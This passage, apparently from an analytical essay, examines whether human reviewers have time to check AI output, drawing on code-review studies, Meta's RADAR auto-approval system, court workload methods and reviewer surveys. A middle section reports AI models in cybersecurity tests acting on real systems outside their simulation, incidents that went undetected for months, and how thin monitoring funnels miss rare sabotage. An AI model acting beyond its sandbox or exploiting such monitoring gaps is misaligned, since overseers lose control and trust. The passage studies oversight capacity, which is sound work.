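Chen and Stratton also found that the share of employees who review code rose by 14 per cent, with no significant change in total employment. Dividing the increases in pull requests and lines of code by 1.14 shows that each reviewer had roughly 8 per cent more pull requests and 14 per cent more lines of code to review, a much smaller increase than the delays suggest.

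The number of comments per pull request rose by 35 per cent, but by March 2026 AI agents were writing 23.3 per cent of review comments. If the 35 per cent rise includes agents' comments, human comments per pull request rose by only about 4 per cent (1.35 × 0.767 ≈ 1.04), so the overall rise may not mean that people were reviewing more thoroughly.

Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) reports that reviewers also sent back nearly twice the share of pull requests for corrections. Patent examiners with too few hours, by contrast, approved more applications. The higher share of returned pull requests is some evidence that engineers were still reading the code rather than approving it unread, though it could equally mean that the code had got worse. The records don't show how many faults the reviewers missed, so we can't tell from them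 whether the reviews were competent.

Press accounts of how much reviewing AI systems do all give a figure of 10.8 per cent, but they disagree about what it measures. Infobae reports it as the share of pull requests in which AI agents took part, UA.News as the share for which they were responsible, and *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code* as the share of all reviews that they carried out. On any of these readings, people still do most of the reviewing.

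The delays may also be new. In a post on a preliminary version of the study, which covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, Jellyfish wrote that its own data showed pull requests moving faster. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the earlier data mostly covered tools that help a person write code, before companies had many agents submitting code on their own.

#### More code, few more releases

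In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found the same gap between code and finished software among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They matched developers who took up AI tools with similar ones who hadn't, and followed both. With all three generations of tools (autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents), developers saved 180 per cent more changes to their code, but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases.

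Interactive agents raised lines of code by 741 per cent, but pull requests by 65 per cent and releases by 20 per cent, according to IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not estimate the effect of autonomous agents on releases, because those agents can't release software directly.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which means that neither replaces the other well. If we assume for illustration that the two start with equal weight in the standard formula economists use for this, and human effort stays fixed, even unlimited AI effort would raise output by only 26 per cent.

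Review is one of those bottlenecks, along with testing, product decisions and finding users. The study doesn't separate them, so it can't show how much of the shortfall more review time would remove. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in total use. A shortage of reviewers can't explain why use didn't increase.

### How Meta took people out of some reviews

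Meta's records show how quickly the need for code review can outgrow the time available for it. Over one year, significant lines of code per human-submitted change rose by 105.9 per cent, and changes per developer rose by 51 per cent. Agents accounted for more than 80 per cent of the growth in changes. If all changes grew in size by the same proportion, each developer now produces about three times as much code as a year earlier (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1), and colleagues reviewing at the same pace would need about three times as many hours.

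Reviewers evidently didn't have enough time to keep up. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, though Adams and colleagues don't give the figures, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. The fall is evidence of a backlog, but it doesn't show whether people also read faster.

Meta responded with RADAR, a system that approves some changes without a human reviewer. It handles AI-written changes in three steps.

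1. Fixed rules exclude sensitive material, such as code that affects financial reporting, and any source without a good record. A set of instructions for Meta's main code-editing agent, for example, must have caused no production incidents in the previous 60 days.
2. A statistical model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. For trusted sources, only the safer half of changes go on to the next step. For others, only the safest fifth do.
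3. A language model reads the code. It must be able to put every part of the change into a safe category, such as removing unused code or adding tests, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of a bug, a security hole or high complexity sends the change to a person.

Changes that pass go live after a delay, during which a person can still reject them. Some simple edits, which follow a fixed recipe that someone has approved, skip the second and third steps. Changes by human developers go through a stricter version, in which by default only the safest 5 per cent qualify.

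RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them into use. Engineers later reversed RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate of other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate of other changes.

#### Why the incident rates can't be compared

RADAR accepts only changes that are already unlikely to cause trouble, so these rates do not show that it reviews better than people do. Adams and colleagues say the risk model can, for example, flag 10 per cent of changes and catch 60 per cent of those that go on to cause incidents. The flagged tenth then has six times the average incident rate (60 ÷ 10), and the remaining nine-tenths have 0.44 times the average (40 ÷ 90). So even if nobody reviewed either group, the unflagged changes would cause incidents at less than a thirteenth of the rate of the flagged ones.

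RADAR selects more strictly than that and applies two more filters, so selection might explain most or even all of a fiftyfold difference. How often engineers reverse a change also depends on how closely anyone looks at it afterwards, and a mistake in a routine clean-up may get less attention than one in a new feature.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random, and that their figures don't establish cause and effect. They add in a footnote that experts examined all the production incidents and apparently judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. Their judgement is more relevant than the ratio because it concerns the changes that RADAR approved, but the experts made it knowing how each case had turned out.

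The evidence on loosening the rules is weaker. Meta raised the risk limit so that the safest 50 per cent of changes could qualify, up from the safest 25 per cent, and the paper concludes that safety did not suffer. But it gives only one pair of rates for all 535,000 changes, without separate rates for before and after Meta raised the limit, so the combined figures could hide a later rise in incidents.

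For a fair test, Meta could give human reviewers a random sample of the changes that RADAR approves, with enough time to review them properly, and count the faults they find. It could also do this with planted faults. If the reviewers found almost nothing, their time would be better spent on other work.

#### What the time savings mean

Both of the paper's time measures are elapsed times, so neither gives the number of hours that reviewers saved. The median time that a change spends waiting for review and under review was 35 per cent lower for RADAR than for human review. The paper also reports a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time from publishing a change to closing it, which is impossible because a 100 per cent reduction would bring it to zero. Perhaps changes that people reviewed took 330 per cent longer than RADAR's, which would make the reduction about 77 per cent.

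Those hours may also be fewer than the number of changes suggests, because RADAR takes the quick ones. The changes left for people are harder on average, so the average human review should take longer. Longer reviews after such a system arrives therefore don't necessarily mean that reviewers have become slow, and an unchanged average would be more worrying.

### How much agent activity laboratory staff read

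AI laboratories also use automated systems to decide what people read. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, calculates how many transcripts of agent activity pass through each stage of monitoring at Anthropic.

| Stage | Transcripts per week |
|---|---|
| Agents produce | 50–100 million |
| AI monitors flag as possibly harmful | about 100,000 |
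| Staff read | about 50 |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. The share of transcripts that the monitors flag, one or two per thousand, comes from a separate publication on the pace of the company's AI development. Pistillo and colleagues divided the 100,000 flagged transcripts by that share to get the total number of transcripts, which covers only the company's most-used internal platform. Staff therefore read about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and at most about one in a million of all transcripts. OpenAI's figures imply that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its internal coding agents' transcripts reach a person.

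A second automated stage filters the 100,000 suspicious transcripts, removing those it classifies as false alarms and passing about 50 on to researchers, according to a reading of the risk report by the blog rud.is (2026). The researchers may have plenty of time for each one. At half an hour each, 50 transcripts would take 25 hours a week, less than one full-time job, while all 100,000 would take 1,250 full-time staff.

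These records do not show people rushing. Anthropic keeps the reading manageable by limiting what reaches its readers, so the quality of the whole check depends on the automated stages before them. If, for example, the monitors flag 90 per cent of serious cases, the second stage passes on 80 per cent of those, and the reader recognises 90 per cent of what arrives, the whole system catches about 65 per cent. Unlimited reading time would raise that to 72 per cent at most.

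Nobody outside Anthropic knows the real percentages, and Anthropic may not either. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it had not extensively evaluated the summarising and human review steps. They propose planting flaws throughout the agents' activity and measuring the share that gets past both the monitors and the human reviewers.

#### Does sampling solve the problem?

A company that can't review every AI output could review a random sample, which works well for measuring common faults. If agents leave out a necessary test in 10 per cent of their changes, a few hundred careful reviews will show it, and the company can correct the agents without reading the rest.

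Random sampling works badly for rare and serious events. If ten of the 100,000 transcripts flagged in a week record real sabotage, a random sample of fifty has a 0.5 per cent chance of including any of them. If staff read fifty at random and find nothing wrong, up to 5.8 per cent of the flagged transcripts, or 5,800 a week, could still be bad at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If they read 300 and found nothing wrong, that upper limit would still be about 1,000 a week.

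With random sampling, people will not see most such events. Selecting the most suspicious transcripts gives a much better chance of finding sabotage, but it doesn't show how much the selection missed. A company can get some of both benefits by having staff read the transcripts its filter selects, plus a few hundred chosen at random from those it rejected. Reading 300 more at half an hour each would take about four more people. That seems a modest increase in staff for an independent check on the filter, although it would still reveal only mistakes that the filter makes fairly often.

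Some outputs don't need this much reading. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that a person would take roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time reading to get through the 130 billion tokens, or fragments of text, that OpenAI's agents generated while solving the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. But the agents produced a proof that a computer could check, so nobody had to read their working. A computer can't check in the same way whether an agent turned off a server's logging on purpose.

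#### Records that nobody had read

A complete record is useful only if someone or something searches it for the right signs. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that AI models in its cybersecurity tests had acted on real systems outside the simulation. By Anthropic's own account, as cited in a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, an April incident went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began searching its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. That first search missed some transcripts, which included another incident, from January.

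Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reviewed those. One person working full-time would have needed about 770 years to review the flagged transcripts alone, at ten minutes each. Using an AI system was the only practical way to search them, but the result depends on Claude's judgement about the behaviour of other versions of Claude.

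When an agent is still running, the delay before someone acts also matters. In an incident OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes, and a person started looking three minutes later. Staff did not stop the agent for another two and a half hours. Anthropic reports that its staff almost always read transcripts within a week of the activity, which is soon enough to study a pattern of behaviour but not to interrupt it.

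A sudden rise in flags would lengthen these delays. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that an incident producing 5,000 flags would take years to clear at 50 transcripts a week. They concede that a company could speed up in an emergency. Staff may also be able to read many more than 50, which is just the number the filter passes on. Neither company has published how many transcripts its staff could review competently in a week.

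Developers can instead make the agents wait for review. After the incidents, Anthropic paused its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models learn by trial and error. It has since restarted most of them with a new automated monitor, but some remain paused until people can review them by hand, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Reviewers of those environments can take as long as they need, but having too few reviewers delays training.

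## How courts and public defenders work out the time their staff need

An organisation deciding how many reviewers to employ needs to know how much time reviews require, but review logs show only how much time was used. American courts face the same problem when they ask a legislature to pay for more judges. Counting cases is little help, because a murder case can take a judge days and a speeding ticket about a minute. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a non-profit that advises courts, has assessed judges' workloads in more than 25 states since 2000. Its method combines logs of judges' time with judges' own views on whether that time is enough.

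### Turning logged hours into case weights

*Workload Assessment Study for Indiana Trial Court Judicial Officers* (Tallarico, Kehner and colleagues, 2024) describes how the National Center for State Courts (NCSC) worked out how much time Indiana's judges need for their cases. For four weeks from 5 February 2024, 497 of the state's 507 judges and other judicial officers recorded all their working time, including evenings and weekends. They spent 334,072 minutes on misdemeanours over 19 working days. At that rate, they would spend 3,745,123 minutes in a working year of 213 days. Indiana gets an average of 90,336 new misdemeanour cases a year, so each case takes an average of 41 minutes of a judge's time, which is called its *case weight*.

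*Florida Judicial Workload Assessment* (Ostrom, Monaghan and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar four-week study that the NCSC ran in Florida in autumn 2023. The table gives some of the weights from the two time studies, before any adjustment.

| Case type | Indiana (minutes) | Florida (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic and other minor infractions | 1 | 0.6 |
| Eviction | 13 | 18 |
| Misdemeanour | 41 | 28 |
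| Guardianship | 85 | 93 |
| Child abuse or neglect | 266 | 301 |
| Murder | 1,692 | 3,177 (capital cases only) |

Infractions make up a quarter of Indiana's cases but take less than 1 per cent of the time judges spend on cases, so a court that counted all cases equally would badly misjudge its workload. Case weights also differ between Indiana and Florida, partly because the two states sort cases differently. Florida, for example, has a separate category for drink-driving, with a weight of 89 minutes. A software company that borrowed another company's weight for a "medium" code change would have the same problem, because the two companies may define "medium" differently.

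These studies calculate a case weight by adding up the time spent on cases at different stages, rather than following each case from start to finish. In any four weeks, some murder cases are just beginning while others are at trial or awaiting sentence. The method works if the mix is typical and the court is keeping up with new cases. A team that is falling behind would get weights that are too low. Suppose 300 code changes arrive in a week and engineers review only 240 of them, at 20 minutes each. Dividing their 4,800 minutes by the 300 arrivals gives a weight of 16 minutes instead of 20. A review team should divide by the number of reviews it completed.

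To find how many judges a court needs, the NCSC multiplies the number of new cases of each type by that type's weight, adds up the results and divides by the minutes one judge has for cases in a year. Indiana's figure is 83,070 minutes, which is 213 eight-hour days less 90 minutes a day for meetings, administration and other duties. By this calculation the state needs about 469 judicial officers, and it has 499. But 23 of its 92 counties have too few, including Allen County, which has 23 officers and needs 28. A software company can likewise have enough reviewers in total but too few who can review encryption code.

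### Asking judges whether the time is enough

Suppose a judge has sixteen hearings in a four-hour morning and gives each one fifteen minutes because that is all the time there is. The judge will log fifteen minutes per hearing, and that figure will become the weight. The court will then appear to have exactly enough judges, even if each hearing needed twenty-five minutes. Both NCSC teams therefore treat their time studies as a record of what judges do, which may differ from what they should do.

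A time study does detect a shortage when staff work overtime to cover it. Florida's circuit judges, who handle the more serious cases, logged 6.9 hours a day on cases, while the formula allows six. The extra hours raise the case weights and therefore the number of judges the formula produces. When judges hurry through cases instead, the weights and the number of judges fall.

The NCSC surveys judges to check whether they are rushing their work. In both states it asked them to rate the statement "I have sufficient time, on a regular basis, to get my work done" on a five-point scale. In Florida, 879 of 1,377 judicial officers (64 per cent) completed the survey, and 46 per cent of respondents agreed with the statement. Agreement was 41 per cent among circuit judges and 97 per cent among hearing officers for civil traffic cases.

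In Indiana, 359 of the 507 people surveyed (71 per cent) responded, and the average rating was 3.32. Tallarico and colleagues count any average above 3 as favourable, so the only problem they found was with time for lunch and breaks, which averaged 2.99. Yet when respondents to the same survey were given a list of possible obstacles to doing the job well, half chose heavy workload and 31 per cent chose lack of time. Judges often explain this kind of contradiction by saying that they do finish their work, but not within a 40-hour week.

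The two states' results could describe the same answers, even though they sound different. If 46 per cent of judges chose 4, 40 per cent chose 3 and 14 per cent chose 2, the average would be 3.32. One report could then say that most judges don't regularly have enough time, and the other that judges are generally satisfied. An organisation surveying its reviewers should publish the share who gave each answer.

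Florida's survey was more useful because judges also answered questions about each type of case. They rated how often they had time to handle it "at a level of quality to your satisfaction", from 1 (almost never) to 5 (almost always). Ten per cent answered 1 or 2 for property crimes, compared with 30 per cent for *juvenile dependency* cases, which involve children who may have suffered abuse or neglect. Judges then picked the type of case that worried them most and ticked the tasks for which more time would improve the quality of justice. Of the 37 who answered about juvenile dependency, 17 ticked the hearings where a judge reviews how a child's case is going.

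### How panels adjust the weights

In April 2024, six panels of five to nine experienced Florida judges met to look at the case weights alongside the survey results. They could raise or lower a weight but had to give a reason. The juvenile panel first raised the weight for dependency cases from 301 to 311 minutes, because more of the children have mental health disorders or special needs. It then went up to 315 to allow more time for judicial review, the task that judges had ticked most often. (The main table of final weights gives 316.)

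Those last four minutes do little to address the complaint. Across about 10,500 dependency cases a year, they add up to a little over half of one judge's working year for the whole state. Across the circuit courts, the panels' changes added only about 3 per cent to the time judges had logged, although most circuit judges had said they didn't regularly have enough time. The panels may have been right to add so little, because the logged hours already included overtime, and for most types of case fewer than a third of judges reported a shortage. But the panels may also have anchored on the measured times they were shown.

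Panels changed some weights for reasons other than haste. The panel on county criminal cases raised the weight for traffic crimes other than drink-driving from 10 to 15 minutes, because a new law required jail time for driving without a valid licence and the judges expected more trials. Across 184,000 cases a year, the extra five minutes add up to almost 15 judges' worth of work, so about half of the 29 additional county judges that the assessment called for depended on one panel's forecast.

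In Indiana, a committee of judges left almost every weight unchanged but raised the daily allowance for other duties from the 78 minutes judges had logged to 90, the average across the NCSC's studies over the past fifteen years. Judges in focus groups had said that this work was growing and that some of it had gone unrecorded. The extra twelve minutes a day added about 14 to the number of judges the state needs.

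The committee also rejected one weight as implausible. The time study gave cases seeking life without parole a weight of 1,078 minutes, less than the 1,692 for a murder, so the judges kept the previous study's weight of 2,649 minutes. Prosecutors file only about five of these cases a year, too few to measure with four weeks of logs. A company will have the same trouble measuring review time for rare changes, such as those to its payment system's encryption keys.

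The final number is only advice to the people who control the budget. Florida's assessment called for 84 more judges in all. The Florida Supreme Court, which tells the legislature each year how many judges the state needs, also considers local conditions that each circuit's chief judge describes. In November 2025 it asked for 25 new judges. The Capitolist, a Florida news site, reports that the indicators showed a need for more, but that the court chose a gradual approach because of the state's finances. The gap between the two numbers is visible because the court didn't lower the case weights to fit the budget.

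### Starting from what a lawyer ought to do

Public defenders represent people who can't afford a lawyer, and in many American states they have carried very heavy caseloads for decades. A time study of an overloaded office would mostly show how little time its lawyers have for each case. Researchers from the RAND Corporation, the NCSC and elsewhere instead asked 33 experienced criminal defence lawyers how many hours a lawyer needs, on average, to represent a client properly under professional standards. RAND published the results in 2023 as the National Public Defense Workload Study.

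They used the *Delphi method*, a structured way of reaching a group estimate. Experts typically give their own figures, then see how the others answered, discuss the differences and revise. Florida's panels used a variant of it to adjust measured times, whereas the defence lawyers estimated the hours directly.

| Type of case | Hours per case |
|---|---|
| Felony with a possible sentence of life without parole | 286 |
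| Murder | 248 |
| Least serious felonies | 35 |
| More serious misdemeanours | 22.3 |
| Less serious misdemeanours | 13.8 |

These figures influenced a Washington State Supreme Court rule issued in June 2025, which cut a public defender's annual limit from 150 felonies to 47 (Grisso, 2025, *WA Supreme Court issues rule to reduce public defense caseloads*). A defender who takes misdemeanours instead may take 120. Forty-seven of the least serious felonies at 35 hours each take 1,645 hours, and 120 of the less serious misdemeanours at 13.8 hours each take 1,656, so both limits imply about 1,650 hours of casework a year. The old limit would have left 11 of those hours for each felony.

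#### Objections to the experts' hours

The state's cities, which pay for much of its public defence, opposed the change. The Association of Washington Cities lists their objections in *Washington Supreme Court holds second indigent defense hearing where cities turned out* (2024). The cities argued that the researchers came from advocacy organisations, that nobody had studied Washington itself, and that the limits would cost cities $400 million a year and require more lawyers than there are.

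Cost and a shortage of lawyers are reasons to introduce limits slowly, but they don't affect how long a case takes. According to the Washington State Office of Public Defense's *Supreme Court Issues Order Regarding Adoption of Public Defense Caseload Standards*, the limits phase in over ten years from 2026, and the court plans to evaluate progress after three. The state bar association had proposed a three-year phase-in. Even so, in February 2026 The Spokesman-Review quoted a state legislator as saying that tripling the need for lawyers would not solve a shortage of them.

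The cities' charge of bias is more serious, but it should have been aimed at the 33 experts rather than at RAND and the NCSC, which are research organisations. The experts were defence lawyers, who have an interest in lighter caseloads. They may also remember their hardest cases best, or describe how a model lawyer would work rather than what helps a client. The study didn't compare the results of clients whose lawyers spent 35 hours on a case with those whose lawyers spent 20, so it can't show what the extra hours achieve.

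A small test in Indiana shows how hard it is to check practitioners' impressions. Every judicial official the NCSC's observers spoke to said that interpreters make hearings much longer. The observers timed 125 in-person hearings, and the 29 with an interpreter averaged 7 minutes 43 seconds, against about 6 minutes for the others. But only 28 per cent of hearings with an interpreter ran longer than the overall average, compared with 35 per cent of those without one, and Tallarico and colleagues concluded that the data didn't support the officials' view. That seems too harsh, because workload depends on the average, which a few very long hearings can raise. With so few hearings, though, the difference could be chance.

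The two approaches probably err in opposite directions. Florida's judges began with logged time and raised it by about 3 per cent, while the defence lawyers began with professional duties and arrived at hours that require three times as many lawyers for felonies. A team that reviews AI outputs can do better than either because, unlike a court, it can plant errors and measure how long reviewers take to reach the agreed catch rate. It would then need an expert panel only for outputs too rare or too dangerous to test.

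### A workload formula for a review team

Once a team has a weight for each type of output, the courts' arithmetic shows whether it has enough reviewers:

load = (items × minutes per item, added up over all types) ÷ (reviewers × minutes available per reviewer)

Suppose a software company's agents submit 300 code changes a week. The weights here are illustrative, and a real company would have to measure its own.

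| Size of change | Changes per week | Weight (minutes) | Review time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 200 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Medium | 80 | 30 | 2,400 |
| Large | 20 | 90 | 1,800 |
| Total | 300 | – | 6,200 |

The total review time needed is a little over 103 hours a week. The company's twelve reviewers can each spend eight hours a week on reviews, or 96 hours between them, so the load is 108 per cent of capacity. Large changes are one in fifteen changes but take 29 per cent of the review time, which a manager who only counted changes would miss.

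If reviewers take the time they need, the backlog grows by more than seven hours of work every week. In practice they may speed up instead, and the effect on errors depends on which reviews they shorten. Suppose the weights allow reviewers enough time to catch 95 per cent of errors and the exponential search formula holds. If reviewers shorten every review by 7 per cent, the share of errors they miss rises from 5 to about 6 per cent. If they save all the time on large changes, each of those gets 68 minutes instead of 90, and the share of errors missed in them doubles to 10 per cent.

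### Why a team needs spare time

A thirteenth reviewer would bring the available time to 104 hours a week, and the work takes 103 hours and 20 minutes. That would be enough for the regular work, but it would leave only 40 minutes a week to clear any backlog. If an agent finished a big project and submitted ten additional large changes at once, that would add 15 hours of work.

| Reviewers | Load | Spare time per week | Weeks to clear the extra 15 hours |
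|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 108% | none | never |
| 13 | 99% | 40 minutes | 22.5 |
| 14 | 92% | 8 hours 40 minutes | 1.7 |
| 15 | 86% | 16 hours 40 minutes | 0.9 |

The thirteen reviewers will almost certainly have another busy week before they have recovered from the first. Quiet weeks don't make up for busy ones, because a reviewer with nothing to review on Tuesday can't save that hour for Friday. Queues therefore grow sharply even before a team reaches full load.

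How sharply depends on the mix of short and long reviews, which the simpler queueing formula for pull requests left out. Again with random arrivals and one reviewer, the average wait before a review starts is

*u* ÷ (1 − *u*) × (average of the squared review times) ÷ (2 × average review time)

where *u* is the load. For this mix of changes, everything after the first fraction comes to 20.5 minutes. At a load of 80 per cent, the average wait is therefore 82 minutes of reviewing time. It rises to 184 minutes at 90 per cent and 389 at 95. A reviewer who spends 96 minutes a day on reviews would take about one, two and four working days to get through those waits.

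Squaring the review times gives long reviews a lot of weight, because every change queued behind a 90-minute review has to wait for it. If all 300 changes took the average 20.7 minutes, the waits would be half as long at the same load. Splitting large changes into smaller ones may shorten the queue, provided reviewers can still spot faults in how the pieces fit together.

Work waits much less in a queue shared by a team than in a single reviewer's queue, because someone on the team is usually about to finish. That benefit shrinks if only two of the fifteen reviewers can review database code. The company in this example could sensibly start with fifteen reviewers, and fourteen might be enough if its agents submit work steadily.

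### Where AI review differs from court work

Court weights go out of date slowly enough for occasional studies to be useful. Florida's rules call for a review at least every five years, and Tallarico and colleagues recommend one every five to seven. Weights can still change a lot between studies. From Florida's 2016 study to its 2024 one, the weight for foreclosures and other property disputes rose from 20 to 62 minutes, and the weight for sex crimes and non-capital homicides fell from 1,130 to 615 minutes.

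AI outputs change much faster. At Meta, the average code change that people submitted roughly doubled in length in a year. If review time grows in proportion to length, a weight set at such a company would be 10 per cent too low after about seven weeks. Indiana's assessment took nearly a year from the committee's first planning meeting to the published report. After that long, the company's weight would be too low by almost half.

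A company could repeat a one-week time study every quarter and whenever it switches to a new model. It would also help to attach weights to things reviewers can measure, such as the number of changed lines or the parts of the program affected, because what counts as a "small" change will drift as agents take on bigger tasks. Between studies, Indiana's plan lets a panel revise a single weight when the law changes. A company could do the same when it adopts a new coding agent, although engineers who have used it for only a week won't have much experience to draw on.

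The number of items is also harder to forecast for AI review than for courts. Both states average three years of cases to smooth out unusual years. When claims over car accidents and other negligence nearly tripled in Florida after a change in the law, the judges' committee treated the jump as a one-off and left that year out. A company whose agents suddenly submit three times as many changes would be unwise to assume that the increase is a one-off.

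The courts' method of logging time would also need to change for AI review. Florida's judges recorded their work in five-minute blocks, which are too coarse for a reviewer who approves a small change in two minutes. Review software can record such short reviews, as long as someone checks its estimates against what reviewers actually did.

However, a company can limit how many changes its agents submit, whereas a court can't turn away lawful cases because its judges are busy. With twelve reviewers and 96 hours, the company could hold back five of the twenty large changes each week, which would reduce the load to just under 100 per cent. To reach the 86 per cent load that fifteen reviewers would have, it would need to hold back about 21 hours of review work, or a fifth of what the agents produce.

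## Surveys asking reviewers whether they have enough time

Like judges' time logs, records of AI review don't show what a hurried person left out. An engineer who approves a change to the refund code without looking at its tests knows they were skipped, but the log contains only an approval after six minutes. A *sufficiency survey* asks workers whether they have enough time to do their work properly. It costs much less than a trial with planted errors, but the value of the answers depends on how the questions are worded and who replies.

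### Patent examiners

The survey behind GAO's *Patent Office Should Define Quality, Reassess Incentives, and Improve Clarity* (2016) is a good model. Between August and November 2015, the audit agency surveyed a random sample of 3,336 American patent examiners, out of 7,825 who had been in the job for at least a year. It sampled separately from each of nine technology groups so that even the small ones would have enough respondents. Of the examiners surveyed, 2,669 (80 per cent) replied.

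The main question in GAO's *Survey of Patent Examiners* was "Given a typical workload do you have sufficient time to complete a thorough examination?"

| Answer | Estimated share of all examiners |
|---|---|
| Much more time than needed | 4% |
| Somewhat more time than needed | 7% |
| About as much time as needed | 19% |
| Somewhat less time than needed | 43% |
| Much less time than needed | 27% |

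About 70 per cent of examiners said they lacked the time for a thorough examination, with a margin of error of at most six percentage points. Examiners have a reason to exaggerate because they want more hours, but other evidence also suggests that they lack time. Promotions that cut examiners' hours also raised the share of applications they granted. In a 2015 study by the patent office's economists, which GAO cites, patents from senior examiners had 26 per cent higher odds of being involved in an infringement lawsuit than similar patents from junior examiners. Officials attributed this to the extra time and supervision that junior examiners get.

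GAO also asked examiners how much unpaid overtime they had worked in the past six months to meet their minimum output, and more than 70 per cent had worked some. Examiners who rely on overtime to do their work properly might still say they have enough time. GAO therefore asked examiners twice how confident they were of finding the most relevant prior art, first within the time allotted and then with any voluntary overtime included. If they are much more confident the second time, the quality of their work depends on that overtime.

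Some of GAO's summary figures sound more dramatic than the underlying answers. GAO reports that nearly 70 per cent of examiners felt pressure to avoid time-consuming decisions, but this includes 13 per cent who felt only "a little". About 35 per cent felt moderate pressure or a lot. The finding that 70 per cent were short of time is firmer, because it excludes everyone who chose "about as much time as needed".

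The survey also suggested ways to reduce the time examiners need. Examiners were more likely to be short of time when they received fewer clearly written applications. About 92 per cent said they would examine more effectively if the office limited the number of *dependent claims*, which add detail to an earlier claim in the same application. An organisation that asks only whether people want more time will miss these remedies.

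#### What the patent office did next

GAO recommended that the office analyse how much time examiners need. The office told the Senate Judiciary Committee that in October 2019 it began giving examiners extra time for applications with many claims, long descriptions or many pages of disclosed earlier work. Examiners with the smallest time allotments also got more. The increase averaged about 9 per cent across all examiners.

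According to the office, the number of decisions that broke patent law's requirements then fell by 27 per cent, from 2,708 in the 2020 fiscal year to 1,984 in 2023. This is weak evidence that the extra time worked. The 2020 fiscal year began in October 2019, just as the new allotments did, so there is no figure from before the change. The count could also fall if the office checked fewer decisions. GAO concluded in a 2025 report that the office had not rigorously evaluated the effect of the added time.

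Examiners told GAO that they still didn't have enough time. For that report, GAO held six focus groups with nearly 50 randomly selected examiners instead of repeating the survey, so it has no new percentage to compare with the earlier 70 per cent. Examiners in every group described working unpaid hours, and those in some groups described taking paid holiday to catch up on applications. One examiner said that asking for additional time was "a cardinal sin".

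The US patent office (USPTO) has since raised its output targets. Its slides *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025) explain the performance rules for the fiscal year that began in October 2025. Examiners now have to reach 100 per cent of their output target for a "fully successful" rating, up from 95 per cent. For examiners at GS-15, the top grade, the target itself also rose by about 7 per cent. A GS-15 examiner who only just met the old standard therefore has to produce 13 per cent more per hour, which leaves 12 per cent less time for each application and would more than cancel a 9 per cent increase.

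The same rules raise the minimum number of in-depth quality checks per examiner from two a quarter to four, and require supervisors to review senior examiners' first decisions before they go out. These checks may catch some errors caused by haste, if the supervisors have enough time themselves.

### Nurses and the work they leave undone

Hospital researchers often ask nurses what they didn't get done, which is easier to answer than whether they had "enough" time. In *'Care left undone' during nursing shifts* (2014), Jane Ball and colleagues gave 2,917 nurses in 46 English hospitals a list of 13 tasks, such as comforting patients and updating care plans. The nurses marked the necessary tasks they had left undone on their last shift for lack of time. Most nurses (86 per cent) marked at least one task, and the most common was comforting or talking with patients, at 66 per cent.

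Nurses who rated safety on their ward as "failing" had left an average of 7.8 tasks undone, compared with 2.4 for those who rated it "excellent". On its own, this is weak evidence, because the same nurses supplied both answers and an unhappy nurse may answer every question more negatively.

A later study by Ball and others, *Post-operative mortality, missed care and nurse staffing in nine countries* (2018), avoided that problem by comparing survey replies from 26,516 nurses with hospital records of deaths among 422,730 surgical patients in 300 European hospitals. A 10 per cent increase in missed care was associated with 16 per cent higher odds (95 per cent confidence interval 4 to 29 per cent) that a patient would die within 30 days of admission. If 10 patients in 1,000 would otherwise die, that increase means between one and two more deaths.

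Nurses' answers predict patient outcomes, at least when researchers compare whole hospitals. This doesn't show that missed care caused the deaths, because a badly run hospital may have both rushed nurses and poor surgeons. But each additional patient per nurse was associated with 7 per cent higher odds of death, and missed care appeared to account for part of that link, which makes a causal effect more plausible.

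A company could test its reviewers' answers in a similar way, by checking whether the teams that report skipping more steps also miss more planted errors. It would need many teams, because with only five or six, one unusual team could produce the whole pattern.

### Code reviewers at one large company

The fullest survey of people who review AI-written code is reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026). They don't name the company they surveyed, but three of the four authors work at Microsoft and the fourth was an intern there. They first interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and then based a survey on the interviews. In July and August 2026 they emailed it to 28,130 randomly chosen people who had recently commented on code. They analysed 2,590 responses, some of them unfinished,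 from about 9 per cent of those invited. The typical respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review.

Of the 911 respondents who answered, 62 per cent agreed and 18 per cent disagreed that "keeping up with the volume and pace" of code they were expected or wanted to review had been difficult over the past six weeks. Among 825 respondents who had worked as developers before their colleagues used AI to write code, 56 per cent said keeping up had become harder and 22 per cent said it had become easier.

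Other questions were about how often particular problems came up. Between 638 and 905 people answered each, because the survey had two versions and most questions were optional. About 316 also compared the present with the time before AI-written code.

| Reviewer's experience | At least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often than before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
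| Felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| Reviewing got in the way of other duties | 28% | 32% | 21% |

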